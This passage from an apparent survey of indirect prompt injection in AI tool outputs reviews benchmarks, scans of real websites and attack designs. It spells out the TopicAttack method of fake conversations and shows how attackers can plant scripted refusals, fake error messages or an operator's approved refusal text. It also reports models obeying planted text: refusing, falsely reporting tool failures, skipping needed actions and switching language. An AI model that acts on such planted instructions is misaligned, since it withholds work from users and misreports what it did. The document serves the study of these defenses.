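| Gemma 4 26B | off → on | 19.0 → 69.7% | 80.0 → 87.0% | 88.3 → 92.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | off → on | 3.6 → 52.8% | 82.3 → 46.2% | 87.9 → 46.7% |

GPT 5.4 already refused almost every unauthorized action without reasoning, so reasoning could add little there. It is less clear why reasoning helps so much with format instructions. One possible explanation is that a reply's opening words influence the rest of it, and private reasoning gives the model a chance to check where an instruction came from before writing them.

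Grok 4.20's results fit this account as far as format is concerned, but they contradict any general claim that reasoning protects a model. Resistance to unauthorized actions and disclosure was around 40 points lower in the version with reasoning. xAI serves the two versions as separate models, so they may also differ in training. McCauley and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps the reasoning version is more inclined to carry out every step it finds, including planted ones.

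### How the planted text presents itself

Each of the four delivery variants adds something to the one before. When the instruction only followed the tool's genuine content, models resisted it 75.4% of the time on average. Adding formatting that made the instruction appear to stand outside the tool output lowered resistance to 69.6%. Also acknowledging the genuine content before giving the instruction left the average at 69.6%. Resistance fell to 64.0% when the instruction also asked the model to set the user's task aside.

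Each version contains the one before it, so these figures show the effect of each addition in that order, not its effect alone. Fisher found that models resisted instructions to replace the user's task more than instructions to add to it, but here the last addition, an explicit request to drop the user's task, made the average model more likely to comply. The difference may be due to the models. Among the weaker ones, Nova 2 Lite fell from 46.2% with the plain version to 12.4% with the last, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 41.3% to 19.6%.

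Some stronger models showed the opposite pattern, resisting instructions to switch tasks more often than plain ones. Grok 4.20 with reasoning resisted 77.2% of the task-switching instructions and 50.6% of the plain ones. The difference was much smaller for GPT 5.4 at medium effort (98.6% and 97.6%). These models may have learned to recognize attempted takeovers, and a plain request has fewer signs of one. Similarly, the command to ignore earlier instructions backfired on some models in *Reverse CAPTCHA*.

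An attacker who can test a model in advance will choose whichever version works best on it. Nova 2 Lite's resistance rate against that version is 12.4%, compared with an average of 32.6%. For Grok 4.20 with reasoning, the rate is 50.6%, compared with an average of 61.2%.

The user's wording has a smaller effect. Models resisted 67.7% of injections when the user named the tool to call and 71.6% when the user described the result they wanted. The gap was widest for Kimi K2 Thinking, at 49.2% and 64.1%. McCauley and colleagues suggest that describing the result gives the model a clearer task to return to after it reads the tool output.

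### Scoring the user's task instead

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, measures how well a model completes the user's task when another instruction competes with it. Two of its nine tasks involve tool outputs. In one, the user asks the model to work on the text of a web page, for example by listing its verbs, and the page contains an instruction to do something else, such as translate the text. In the other, the user asks for the shortest username in a Slack channel, and the tool returns the usernames followed by a general-knowledge question. Both questions call for a one-word answer, so no reply can satisfy both.

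This design covers only instructions that replace the user's task. An instruction to add an emoji to the end of a summary would be hard to score this way, because the summary could still be good. But the design can separate the effect of an injection from other difficulties, because Zhang and colleagues gave each model the task in three forms: as a single user message, with the material in a tool output but no conflicting instruction, and with the conflicting instruction included.

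On the web-page task, GPT-4o scored 90.2%, 88.6% and 63.8% in these three forms, and nearly all of its loss came from the planted instruction. Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.0%, 20.3% and 2.2%. Most of its loss had already occurred in the second form, which had no planted instruction, so the model evidently had trouble with tool outputs themselves. Its 2.2% score therefore doesn't show that it obeyed almost every web page it read.

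Across the two tool tasks, models followed only the planted instruction in 66% of their errors and followed both instructions in 9%. In 21%, the planted text only distracted them. For example, a model might leave out the verbs in the planted sentence even though that sentence was part of the page. The benchmark's score therefore understates how often models resisted the planted text, since a third of the errors involved something other than simply following it.

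These results describe models from 2024, before most developers had trained much for the instruction hierarchy. In IH-Benchmark, GPT-4o averaged 61.7% on tool outputs, close to its 63.8% and 62.5% on the two tasks in IHEval. The agreement is partly luck. GPT-4o resisted 99.6% of the attempts at disclosure in IH-Benchmark but 30.5% of the format injections, so a different mix of tests would have given a very different average.

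### Replies that are easy to misjudge

It is hard to tell from a reply whether an injection worked. Suppose an email contains an instruction to include a certain phrase, and the mail assistant tells the user about the instruction, quoting the phrase. A program that searches for the phrase would record this excellent reply as a successful attack. McCauley and colleagues used a judge to decide whether a model had adopted an injection, with a separate grade for replies that expose the injection without adopting it. About 13% of the judged replies received this grade, more than a fifth of those that passed.

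Fisher's rule that a flagged string does not count as a success avoids this problem but creates the opposite one. A model that carries out the instruction in full still counts as having resisted if it mentions that the instruction looks suspicious.

An empty reply can also look like perfect resistance, because it doesn't contain the planted phrase. McCauley and colleagues count empty replies as failures and found 1,145 of them, mostly caused by malformed reasoning that left no visible text. These make up only 0.27% of all evaluations, so they hardly affect the averages. But each configuration has just 13,440 evaluations, so if the empty replies were concentrated in one model, they could change its score by more than eight points. In a simulator, a model may also seem to resist an injection because it never opened the file containing it. McCauley and colleagues checked for this and found that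 the model made the necessary tool call in 98.3% of cases.

Sometimes a planted instruction is too vague to score. *SearchInject* (2026), a study of injections in search results, tested two small models and produced 1,248 judgments. Some of the planted instructions asked for text in a cipher. Five garbled replies at first looked like compliance but turned out not to contain the requested cipher, which left zero confirmed successes. Another 48 judgments stayed unresolved because four of the instructions had not specified the cipher fully, so there was no way to tell whether a reply complied. In such cases, the success rate is more accurately reported as a range than as zero.

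The measured success rate depends on the scoring method, even when the target is clear. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers several kinds of agent, reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% with a language-model judge and 15.4% with a rule-based check. A difference of a few points between two benchmarks may therefore come from the scoring alone.

### Benchmarks that look mainly at actions

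Many researchers prefer to check what an agent has done. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated applications for office work, Slack, travel and banking, with a fixed check for each attacker's goal. The check examines the state of the application after the agent finishes, for example whether the outbox now contains a message to the attacker. They rejected a language-model judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

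Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal from the same application. The first version paired 40 tasks with 6 goals for office work, 21 with 5 for Slack, 20 with 7 for travel and 16 with 9 for banking, for a total of 629 pairs. The goals include sending a security code to an outsider, posting a phishing link, booking an expensive hotel and transferring money. An injection that makes the agent summarize a mailbox in French leaves the outbox and the rest of the application unchanged, so the check for the attacker's goal would not detect it.

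AgentDojo evaluates replies indirectly, by also measuring whether the agent completes the user's task while under attack. This check can depend on the agent's answer, so a refusal would lower the score. Debenedetti and colleagues treat the measure as a kind of robustness to denial of service, and most of the models they tested in 2024 lost 10 to 25 points on it. A complete answer with an advertisement at the end could still pass because it would contain all the required facts.

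Later work has mostly measured actions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) covers 13 models on AgentDojo, with success measured by the state of the application and the record of tool calls. *agentdojo inspect*, a US government extension, adds tests for mass data theft and for running an attacker's code. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) uses AgentDojo to study attacks whose text is refined automatically. GPT-5 resisted most single attempts, but the attack succeeded on a considerably larger share of tasks when it was allowed four attempts. This is a reason to treat any fixed set of injections, including those in IH-Benchmark, as an easier test.

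### Models released since mid-2026

The newest models in IH-Benchmark, such as GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from the first half of 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which came out in November with the company's first open-weight model, has results for several later models. Reflection AI ran 949 attacks per model on a version of AgentDojo, using its own agent software. All the attacks used the same template, in which the planted text is written as if it came from the user and asks the model to carry out the attacker's goal first.

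Without added defenses, the attack succeeded in 0.0% of cases against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, 0.1% against GLM-5.3, and 3.1% against the company's own model, Beam. It succeeded in 43.4% of cases against Inkling 1T, another recent open-weight model, so progress has not been uniform. Inkling also completed only 51.2% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 83.5% without an attack.

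Reflection AI warns against reading too much into a low attack success rate. Nemotron 3 Ultra's rate was 1.2%, but it completed few tasks even when nobody attacked it, so part of its apparent resistance came from not acting. Empty replies can mislead in much the same way. The company also notes that it tested one fixed attack, not attackers who adapt. Zero successes in 949 attempts with the same template is weak evidence that a different template would fail.

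A model that resists unauthorized actions may still follow injected instructions about the form of its reply. GLM 5, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.3, resisted 91.8% of unauthorized actions in IH-Benchmark but only 38.0% of format injections. GLM-5.3 may have improved on both, but a near-perfect score on actions is compatible with very little change on format injections.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) concerns models that turn industrial documents into paperwork such as customs classifications and chemical hazard reports. Planted instructions succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. Instructions to falsify the paperwork succeeded most often, in 74–97% of trials depending on the task, while attempts to extract information succeeded in 61–71%. These rates are much higher than in IH-Benchmark, but both results suggest that it is easier to corrupt a model's replies than to steal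 information.

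## Changing the language, format or topic of a reply

In IH-Benchmark, models resisted planted instructions about format less than any other kind, 49.8% of the time on average. McCauley and colleagues tested six such instructions, and the results were close together. Resistance was lowest for a change of language (45.9%), almost as low for an added disclaimer (46.2%), and no higher than 57.0% for any of the six. Their effects on a summary of someone's mail differ much more:

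| Planted instruction | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Answer in another language | A summary they may be unable to read |
| Append a disclaimer | A complete summary, then a notice that seems to come from the assistant |
| Append an emoji | A complete summary with a stray symbol |
| Write only in capitals | Slower reading, and passwords or file names with the wrong letters in capitals |
| Put the reply in a JSON code block | A data format meant for programs |
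| Replace spaces with underscores | Text that is hard to read and to search |

If models weighed how much an instruction would spoil the answer, one would expect them to resist underscores far more than an emoji. But no two of the six averages differ by more than about 11 points. It seems more likely that a model either accepts harmless-looking requests about style from a tool output or doesn't, whatever the request. (Individual models may still differ in opposite directions, which an average would hide.)

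An altered reply can do more harm when a program reads it. Suppose the mail company's software uses the model to label each email "urgent" or "routine" and sorts the mailbox by label. A person would hardly notice an emoji added to the label, but software that checks for the exact word may not recognize the label. The engineers would then see a fault in their sorting program, with nothing to connect it to a particular email.

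For people, the disclaimer is probably the second worst of the six, after the change of language. The planted text can make it a legal notice, a warning about the information above it, or a recommendation. Since the rest of the reply is a normal summary, the user has little reason to suspect that a stranger chose the last line.

When models followed an injection, they usually followed it completely. In tests where a judge graded whether the model had adopted an injection, 32.4% of replies adopted it in full and only 5.0% in part. This fits the tendency of replies to continue as they began. Injections presumably seldom make a summary switch from English to French halfway through.

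### Telling an injected language switch from other causes

An assistant may reply in French without having followed an injection. The user may have asked for a translation, or the system prompt may say that the company serves French customers. A harder case is a user who asks the assistant to draft an answer to an email whose sender wants a reply in French. The draft should probably be in French, because that would make it more useful to the sender. The sender's wish counts only because the user asked for a draft, so the assistant should still address the user in the user's language.

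Models also change language by accident. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examines this problem in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. The researchers translated three sets of questions so that they could control the language of the question, the retrieved passages, the prompt and the worked examples separately. This lets them test whether foreign-language passages alone pull the answer away from the user's language. Nobody has planted an instruction in these passages, so a defense that looks for injected instructions would not detect the problem.

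If an English speaker asks about a German page and gets an answer in German, the model may have drifted into the page's language or followed an injected instruction. Drift is an unlikely explanation if the answer is in Finnish and nothing in the context is. The surest check is to delete the suspicious sentence and run the same request several times. The switch should disappear if the sentence caused it and persist if the cause was drift. Without that comparison, a German instruction on a German page is hard to judge, because either the instruction or the page could explain a German answer.

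A model can also switch language even after recognizing an injection. Khodayari and Acharya had 13 models summarize web pages containing real injections in a total of 5,200 runs, and checked every reply by hand. In six cases the model explicitly recognized the injection but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

### The language of the planted instruction

The language of the instruction might matter as well as the language of the reply, but most tests of the instruction hierarchy are in English. To test this, Moon, Hwang and Jung introduced XIH-Bench in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (July 2026). It has 78,894 test cases in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese, and they ran it on 13 models.

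Each case sets a higher-ranking instruction against a lower-ranking one that contradicts it. The conflict may be about format, about whether to translate a passage or answer a question on it, about an access code, or about which persona to adopt. The researchers kept the conflict the same and varied the languages of the two instructions, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. They measured

hierarchy compliance rate = score with the conflict / score without it.

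For example, a model that scores 80% without the lower instruction and 48% with it has a rate of 60%. Dividing by the first score avoids counting a model's general weakness in a language such as Hindi as a failure to follow the hierarchy.

XIH-Bench does test tool outputs, in two of its three settings. It doesn't test orders to switch language, however, so it complements the 45.9% figure above and cannot confirm it. These are the average rates when the two instructions share a language and when they do not:

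| Conflict | Same language | Different languages |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 43.9% | 45.4% |
| System message against tool output | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| User against tool output | 55.7% | 62.0% |

Moon and colleagues found that models respected the hierarchy more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The gain averaged 3.0 points and appeared in 12 of the 13 models. Most of it comes from conflicts between a user and a tool output, where the gain is about six points (see the table). In these conflicts, models complied with the hierarchy least when the tool output's instruction was in the user's language, and this held for all six user languages. An attacker targeting a Spanish speaker's assistant would therefore do best to write in Spanish, and most attackers would probably do so anyway.

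Moon and colleagues hypothesize that a difference in language helps a model distinguish the two sources. This would fit the role-confusion account of Ye and colleagues, because a German sentence looks less like the words of a user who has been writing in Spanish. If that account is right, the gain should also be largest for conflicts with the user, but it was small when the user's message was the lower-ranking one.

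The language of a lower-ranking instruction also affects how hard it is to override. Across all three settings, instructions in English tended to be the hardest to override and those in Hindi the easiest. The pattern varies by model. Lower-ranking instructions in Chinese were harder to override in Qwen3-30B, as were those in German, Spanish and French in Mistral Small. For conflicts about format, the language of the lower-ranking instruction mattered more than that of the higher-ranking one. In the six models that the researchers examined most closely, compliance with the higher-ranking instruction in these conflicts ranged from 66.3% when the lower-ranking one was in English to 77.0% when it was in Hindi.

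These effects are small compared with the differences between models. GPT-5 stayed above 95% in every language, while Qwen3-30B averaged around 20%. Every conflict in XIH-Bench is also explicit, pairing an instruction to use one format with an instruction to use an incompatible one. Users who haven't specified a format are in a weaker position, but the benchmark doesn't include such cases.

### Replacing the topic

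An injection can also change the topic of a reply without changing its form. For example, a user asks for a summary of their mail, an email tells the model to write about something else, and the model replies with an essay on the new subject. IH-Benchmark tests this in one of the four families in its task-integrity category. Resistance averaged 66.6% across the category. The family that suppresses a necessary tool call scored 63.9%, so the other three, including the change of topic, must average about 67.5%. The topic family alone could be well above or below that.

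Most models kept to the user's task better than to the expected format. Nova 2 Lite, for example, resisted 44.9% of task-integrity injections but only 5.0% of format injections. One likely reason is that an essay on another subject openly conflicts with the user's request, while an added emoji usually doesn't. GPT 5 Mini at low effort was an exception, resisting 77.5% of format injections and 68.5% of task-integrity injections.

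A sudden change of subject may itself give an injection away. *TopicAttack* (2025) describes an attack that avoids it. If a page about a city contains an order to advertise coffee, a model may stay with the city because the order has nothing to do with the question or the page. The attack therefore places an invented conversation between the page's real content and the order. It works as follows:

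1. The planted text begins with a short fake reply, as if the assistant had already answered the user.
2. Five invented exchanges between a user and an assistant follow. The first is about the subject of the page, and each moves a little closer to the attacker's subject.
3. The attacker's instruction comes next, by which point it looks like the natural next request.
4. A final reminder tells the model to treat anything after it as data. This is meant to counter a defense that repeats the user's real request at the end.

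The attacker doesn't need to know what the user asked, because the page's content gives a good indication. Another language model, GPT-4o in these experiments, writes the conversation.

The researchers tested chatbots on two sets of 900 questions, with planted instructions for phishing, advertising and propaganda. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 on questions from one set, with no defense and with two simple defenses.

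| Attack | No defense | User's request repeated after the page | Page marked as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 28.6% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| Strongest of four older attacks in each condition | 98.3% | 16.2% | 26.8% |
| TopicAttack | 100% | 61.9% | 98.6% |

Without a defense, an older attack did nearly as well as one that changed the topic gradually. The gradual change gave an advantage once the developer added some protection. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with the user's request repeated after the page, an older attack that consists mainly of a fake completed reply succeeded in 26.0% of cases, TopicAttack without its reminder in 46.8%, and the full version in 72.7%. The gradual conversation and the reminder thus each seem to add at least 20 points.

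The paper offers two measurements to explain this. The model assigned the words of the planted instruction a higher probability given the text before them. Its attention, the weight it gives to earlier text when choosing the next word, also shifted from the user's request toward the planted one, and attacks with a larger shift succeeded more often. Neither measurement shows that the smooth transition causes the success, because the invented conversation also imitates the format of a real one, and that alone can mislead a model about who is speaking. The researchers checked whether their particular role labels explained the gain, and found that changing only the labels helped in some conditions and hurt in others.

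The attack counted as successful if the reply contained what the planted instruction asked for, so a correct answer followed by an advertisement would also count. A success rate of 100% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 dropped the user's question every time. The attack may often add a topic to the reply without replacing the original one.

The models in these tests all date from 2024 and 2025, and even some of those resisted the attack. TopicAttack succeeded 0.4% of the time against Llama 3 8B trained with SecAlign to resist injection, but 90.7% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B with the same training. When the attack came after four earlier questions and answers about the page, written by GPT-4o, its success rate against GPT-4.1 with the repeated request fell from 61.9% to 34.4%. On newer models, IH-Benchmark tested a much milder version, a brief acknowledgment of the tool's real content,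 which made no difference on average. It is an open question whether five invented exchanges would still work on the models of late 2026.

### A sixth problem on a quiz with five

Planted text can also add to the user's task, which is harder to recognize as an attack. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment from November with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. Howard made a second PDF that looked identical but had more text in the layer that software reads. The hidden text contained a sixth problem (a simple quadratic equation), a request for any AI solver to identify its provider and version, a request for a cryptographic signature, and a phrase from *The Shining*.

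Howard gave each file to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved the printed problems in the ordinary file, and when given the altered file they also solved the sixth problem correctly. Neither identified itself, repeated the phrase or added the requested signature. The hidden text also reversed the order of two questions, but both assistants kept the printed order.

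Claude and Codex both noticed something odd. Claude wrote that the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex stated that it treated notes directed at an AI as content rather than instructions, but it solved the problem anyway.

What the assistants did is defensible. The user had asked for a complete answer sheet for the attached quiz, so the quiz's problems were part of the request, and a problem doesn't look like an order to an AI. Hidden text isn't always suspicious either, since PDFs often include a text layer for searching or screen readers. A user who reads Claude's note can also delete the sixth answer. But Howard has a point that the user authorized work on the quiz they could see, and the hidden text changed how much work the assistants did. If the user were a student, the teacher could also tell from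 the extra answer that an AI had done the homework.

Howard ran each assistant once per file, so the four answer sheets cannot establish a failure rate. They do suggest that the assistants judged hidden items by what they resembled, rejecting those that looked like known injections and accepting the one that looked like the task. The accepted item is the least conspicuous form of additive instruction, and a defense that looks for commands to an AI would probably miss it.

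### Instructions on real websites

Outside the laboratory, many of the people who plant such text are website owners. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. A program first picked out pages with typical phrases, such as those that address an AI directly. Most of these hits were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google's Gemini model then judged the purpose of the text and whether it fit the page's subject, and people checked the results.

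Google sorted what remained by purpose. Besides a few attempts at theft or destruction, it found four classes that mostly concern what an AI tool says or whether it reads the page:

- Pranks change the assistant's tone. One asks it to write like a bird, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.
- Helpful guidance asks for relevant context in a summary, such as advice to check the facts.
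- Promotion tries to make assistants recommend one business over others. Some of this text seems to come from automated marketing software.
- Deterrence tries to keep AI tools away. Some pages simply ask them not to read the site, while another lures them to a page that never finishes loading.

Google gives no counts for these classes. The 32% rise mentioned earlier applies only to the malicious category, so it is weak evidence of whether pranks or promotion are becoming more common.

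Khodayari and Acharya do have counts, from about half of the October 2025 archive and two smaller sources. They found 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts, which roughly means websites. An injection can have more than one purpose:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
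| Override the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these injections would show up in the model's output, often as a change of topic. Almost none are aimed at theft, the main concern of most security research. One recurring type, found on 1,463 pages, is an instruction to write a story about some subject, and another is an instruction to write an editorial. All the pages with the story instruction are on two hosts, though, so page counts can be misleading.

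Site operators introduced 78.4% of the injections on their own sites. Only 1.4% came from visitors, for example in comments. About 87% were invisible to human readers. Many seem to target programs that collect data in bulk, but an assistant that opens the page for a single user may read them too.

These injections rarely worked when Khodayari and Acharya tested them. Across all 13 models, 3.9% of plain-text summaries followed the planted instruction. The rate was 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML code, but that figure is less reassuring because a fifth of those runs ended in errors, mostly from pages too long for the model. The rate was also 1.1% when the models received structured snapshots of the page, with far fewer errors, so preserving the structure seems to help.

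The gap between 3.9% and the roughly 50% of format injections that models followed in IH-Benchmark has several likely causes. Real pages are long and bury the instruction, whereas the benchmark usually puts it at the end of a short tool output. Nearly all the injections from the web also told the model to abandon its task, and newer models may recognize such commands. But these commands were so common partly because the researchers searched for phrases such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. A polite request to mention something in a summary would often contain none of those phrases, so such requests may be more common than the scans indicate. They may also be more effective than the injections that the scans found.

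### When a site owner asks for added context

Google counts helpful guidance as benign because it only asks for relevant context and doesn't try to prevent a summary. Google adds that the same kind of instruction would become malicious if it spread misinformation or redirected users to other sites. By this standard, whether a request is malicious depends on its content, not on who made it.

Site owners have a reasonable case. Someone who publishes medical advice may want every summary to include the date a doctor last reviewed the advice, and most readers would want to know it. The owner also has few other ways to reach a reader who never opens the page. Khodayari and Acharya decline to blame either side, and they call for machine-readable ways for publishers to state their preferences without attacking anything. The existing one is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors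 should avoid. It doesn't cover summaries, and AI agents don't consistently obey it.

But the user did not ask for the addition and usually can't see the request behind it. A model that appended the notice when told to would fail IH-Benchmark, and rightly so, because a request to add a recommendation has the same form. A model that obeys such requests whenever they seem harmless has to judge each one by its content and will sometimes be wrong, and promoters have an incentive to make their text look like helpful context.

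Much of the difficulty goes away if the model treats the request as information about the page. A good summary might include a review date whether or not the page asks for it. If the model includes the date because it improves the summary, and attributes it to the site, nobody has manipulated the reply. The model can handle promotion the same way, by mentioning that the site describes itself as the leading authority on its subject. Attribution removes most of the benefit to a promoter, because the reader can see whose opinion it is, but an honest owner loses very little.

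## Scripted refusals and false reports of failure

In a scripted refusal, the model declines because planted text instructs it to, often using wording from that text. Some site owners would rather have no summary of their page than one that includes their notice, and they can plant such text to try to prevent one. The text doesn't need to contain anything dangerous that would trigger the model's own caution or a safety filter.

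### How one email can block a summary

Suppose the user of the mail assistant asks for a summary of their ten latest emails. The seventh email tells any AI reading it to reply with one sentence declining the request. The mail tool works, and the program records a successful call. The model therefore has all ten emails, but it replies with the planted refusal. The turn ends there because the model has replied instead of making another tool call.

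The user sees only one sentence and gets no summary of the other nine emails, even though the attacker knew nothing about them. Asking again may not help. In the same conversation, the model reads the planted sentence again along with its earlier refusal, which probably makes another refusal more likely. In a new conversation, the earlier refusal is gone, but the model fetches the same email. Unless the model resists on a later attempt, the problem lasts until newer mail pushes the seventh email out of the latest ten.

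### Four orders that withhold a result

Planted text can also deprive the user of a result by ordering the model to say that the tool failed, to say that the tool's results are unreliable, or to skip a tool call that the task needs. IH-Benchmark has 96 scenarios for each of these orders and another 96 for scripted refusals.

| Order | What the user sees | What the record of tool calls shows | Average resistance in the category |
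|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse in given words | A refusal that need not mention the tool | A successful call | Task integrity, 66.6% |
| Say that the tool failed | A report of an error that never happened | A successful call, which contradicts the reply | Content fidelity, 66.7% |
| Say that the results are unreliable | A warning, with or without a summary | A successful call, which doesn't settle the question | Content fidelity, 66.7% |
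| Skip a needed tool call | A reply that may look complete | A missing call | Task integrity, 66.6% |

McCauley and colleagues publish a separate score only for the instruction to skip a tool call, the 63.9% given earlier. They report only category averages for the other three instructions, and each category also includes quite different injections.

Whether an assistant recites a planted refusal evidently depends heavily on its underlying model. The four task-integrity families count equally in the average, so a model that averages 98.8% must score at least 4 × 98.8 − 300 = 95.2% on each one. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 at medium effort all average at least 98.8%, so they resisted about 95% or more of scripted refusals. Qwen 3 235B averages 3.2%, so it resisted at most 4 × 3.2 = 12.8%.

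A model might ignore the planted wording but still decline to write the summary because the mailbox looks compromised. This seems to be rare. McCauley and colleagues had a language model judge 10,000 replies that had passed the tool-output tests, leaving out two families whose tasks depend on actions. It rated 79.0% of the replies as fully completing the user's task, 16.8% as substantially completing it, and 3.2% as materially incomplete. In about 1%, the model hadn't attempted the task. The sample covers many kinds of injection, so the share of unattempted tasks could be higher for scripted refusals.

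The order to skip a tool call targets an action, and the reply may give no sign of it. Suppose a user asks the assistant to read their latest email and set a reminder for any deadline in it, and the email tells AI readers not to set reminders. The reply could be an accurate summary that never mentions the missing reminder. The 63.9% may slightly understate resistance to such orders, because a model that stops out of caution fails tests that require an action, just as one that obeys the planted text does.

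A false failure report is easier to expose than a refusal, at least for the company, because it contains a claim that the company can check against its own program's records, and a refusal doesn't. If the record shows a successful call that returned ten emails, a simple check can catch a reply that says the mailbox is unavailable.

A false report of failure, however, can be harder for the model to handle than a scripted refusal. When the mail server really is down, the model learns this from an error message in a tool output, and it should believe the message and pass it on. An attacker can therefore plant text that imitates an error message, without giving any order, and the model may report it as fact. The principle that tool outputs are information and not instructions doesn't prevent this, because the model is treating the text as information. The model has to notice that the message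 is in the wrong place, since a real error would normally arrive instead of the emails, not inside one of them.

A warning that the results are unreliable is even harder to check, because some emails are unreliable and a good assistant should say so when a message looks forged. A company that removed all such warnings from replies would also lose the useful ones.

### Why a refusal is easy to script

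A refusal is short enough for the planted text to supply all of it, so the model doesn't have to compose anything. It also ends the turn, so the model has no later step in which it might return to the user's request. Finally, it makes no claim about the emails that could turn out to be wrong, whereas an attacker who wants a false summary has to invent details that will hold up if the user checks the mailbox.

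Familiarity probably matters more than any of these, because models have learned to refuse many kinds of request. An experiment by Alimaskina and colleagues gives some evidence for this. The two models that most often failed to replace their answer with an arbitrary phrase, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, nearly always replaced it with a fixed refusal when told to. The wording of the two orders may explain part of the difference, but both models seem to substitute a refusal more readily than another sentence.

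Research on what happens inside a model when it refuses fits this explanation. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used eleven sets of prompts that models decline. They include harmful requests, requests beyond a model's abilities, questions too vague to answer, and harmless questions that models wrongly refuse. For each set, the researchers averaged the model's internal state at a fixed point close to the start of its reply, then subtracted the average for ordinary prompts. This gave them a direction r for each type of refusal. Most pairs of directions were only moderately similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6 (1 would mean that they were identical). The researchers then pushed the internal state x along one direction at a time while the model was answering:

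x′ = x + αr.

All eleven directions had nearly the same effect. As the strength α increased, the model refused more requests, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

Refusing is therefore a general behavior in these models and doesn't require an objectionable request, which makes it more plausible that a bare order could trigger it. But Joad and colleagues changed the models' internal state directly rather than planting instructions, and their three models are small and fairly old. Nobody seems to have checked whether a planted order to refuse shifts a model's internal state along the same directions.

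Their results also suggest that false failure reports may differ from safety refusals. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests but still refused roughly 30–50% of the prompts about missing abilities and missing information. A statement that the mailbox is unavailable resembles those remaining refusals more than it resembles a safety refusal. If false failure reports do differ from safety refusals, training a model to make fewer unnecessary safety refusals might do little to prevent them.

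However, a scripted refusal is a replacing instruction, and newer models often resist these, as they did in Fisher's weather test. IH-Benchmark's averages for task integrity and format are consistent with this.

Fisher's result may understate how well scripted refusals work. His instruction told models to print a meaningless string, which no model has learned to do in response to a question about the weather. A model can put the warning about unreliable results before a complete summary, so adding it doesn't conflict with the user's request. A scripted refusal probably succeeds less often than an added disclaimer and more often than an order to print nonsense, but no published experiment compares the three on current models.

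### Refusals that an operator has prescribed

An assistant that recites a refusal may be acting correctly. The mail company could tell its assistant to decline legal questions with a sentence that its lawyers have approved. A customer who asks whether a contract is binding should then get that sentence word for word. If an email tells the assistant to give the same sentence to someone who wants a summary, that reply is unauthorized even though the wording is identical.

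An attacker can learn the approved sentence by signing up for the service and asking a legal question. If the attacker then plants that sentence, no filter that looks only at the reply could tell the planted refusal from a real one. A filter would also have to check whether the user had asked for legal advice, which is the company's condition for using the sentence. A request for a summary does not meet that condition, so a more careful attacker would try to make it appear to be met. The planted text could falsely claim that the mailbox is evidence in a lawsuit, so that the assistant applies the company's rule and refuses.

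Models also sometimes fail to give a refusal that their operator has prescribed. In the part of IH-Benchmark where a user challenges the system prompt, McCauley and colleagues tested 99 conflicts at three levels of strictness. At the first level, the system prompt only states a rule, such as a ban on a certain word. The second level also tells the model to ignore attempts to get around the rule, and the third adds a prescribed refusal for such attempts. The average scores at the three levels were 78.3%, 93.2% and 85.0%, respectively.

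The drop from 93.2% to 85.0% looks as if prescribing a refusal made models break the rule more often. The scores don't show this, because the third level is a harder test. To pass, a model has to keep the rule and also give the prescribed refusal:

Pr[pass] = Pr[rule kept] × Pr[prescribed refusal given | rule kept].

A model that politely declines in its own words, without using the banned word, follows the rule but fails the test. With a score of 85.0%, the share of cases in which models followed the rule could therefore be anywhere from 85.0% to 100%, so it may have risen from the earlier 93.2%. If it stayed at 93.2%, models gave the prescribed refusal in 91.2% (85.0 / 93.2) of the cases where they followed the rule.

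Some models must have kept the rule more often at the third level than at the second, because the score rose for ten of the 32 configurations and a model can't pass without keeping the rule. Qwen 3 235B improved from 70.6% to 82.0%. Perhaps weaker models find it easier to recite a refusal than to work out a reply that respects the rule. Qwen 3 235B also resisted at most 12.8% of scripted refusals in tool outputs, so it seems willing to recite one no matter who asks. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1% at the third level. If it kept the rule about as often as before, it gave the refusal its operator scripted less than half the time.

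A company that counts its assistant's refusals by searching replies for the approved sentence would therefore miss those the model phrased in its own words and include any that a stranger had planted.

### Hidden instructions for AI reviewers

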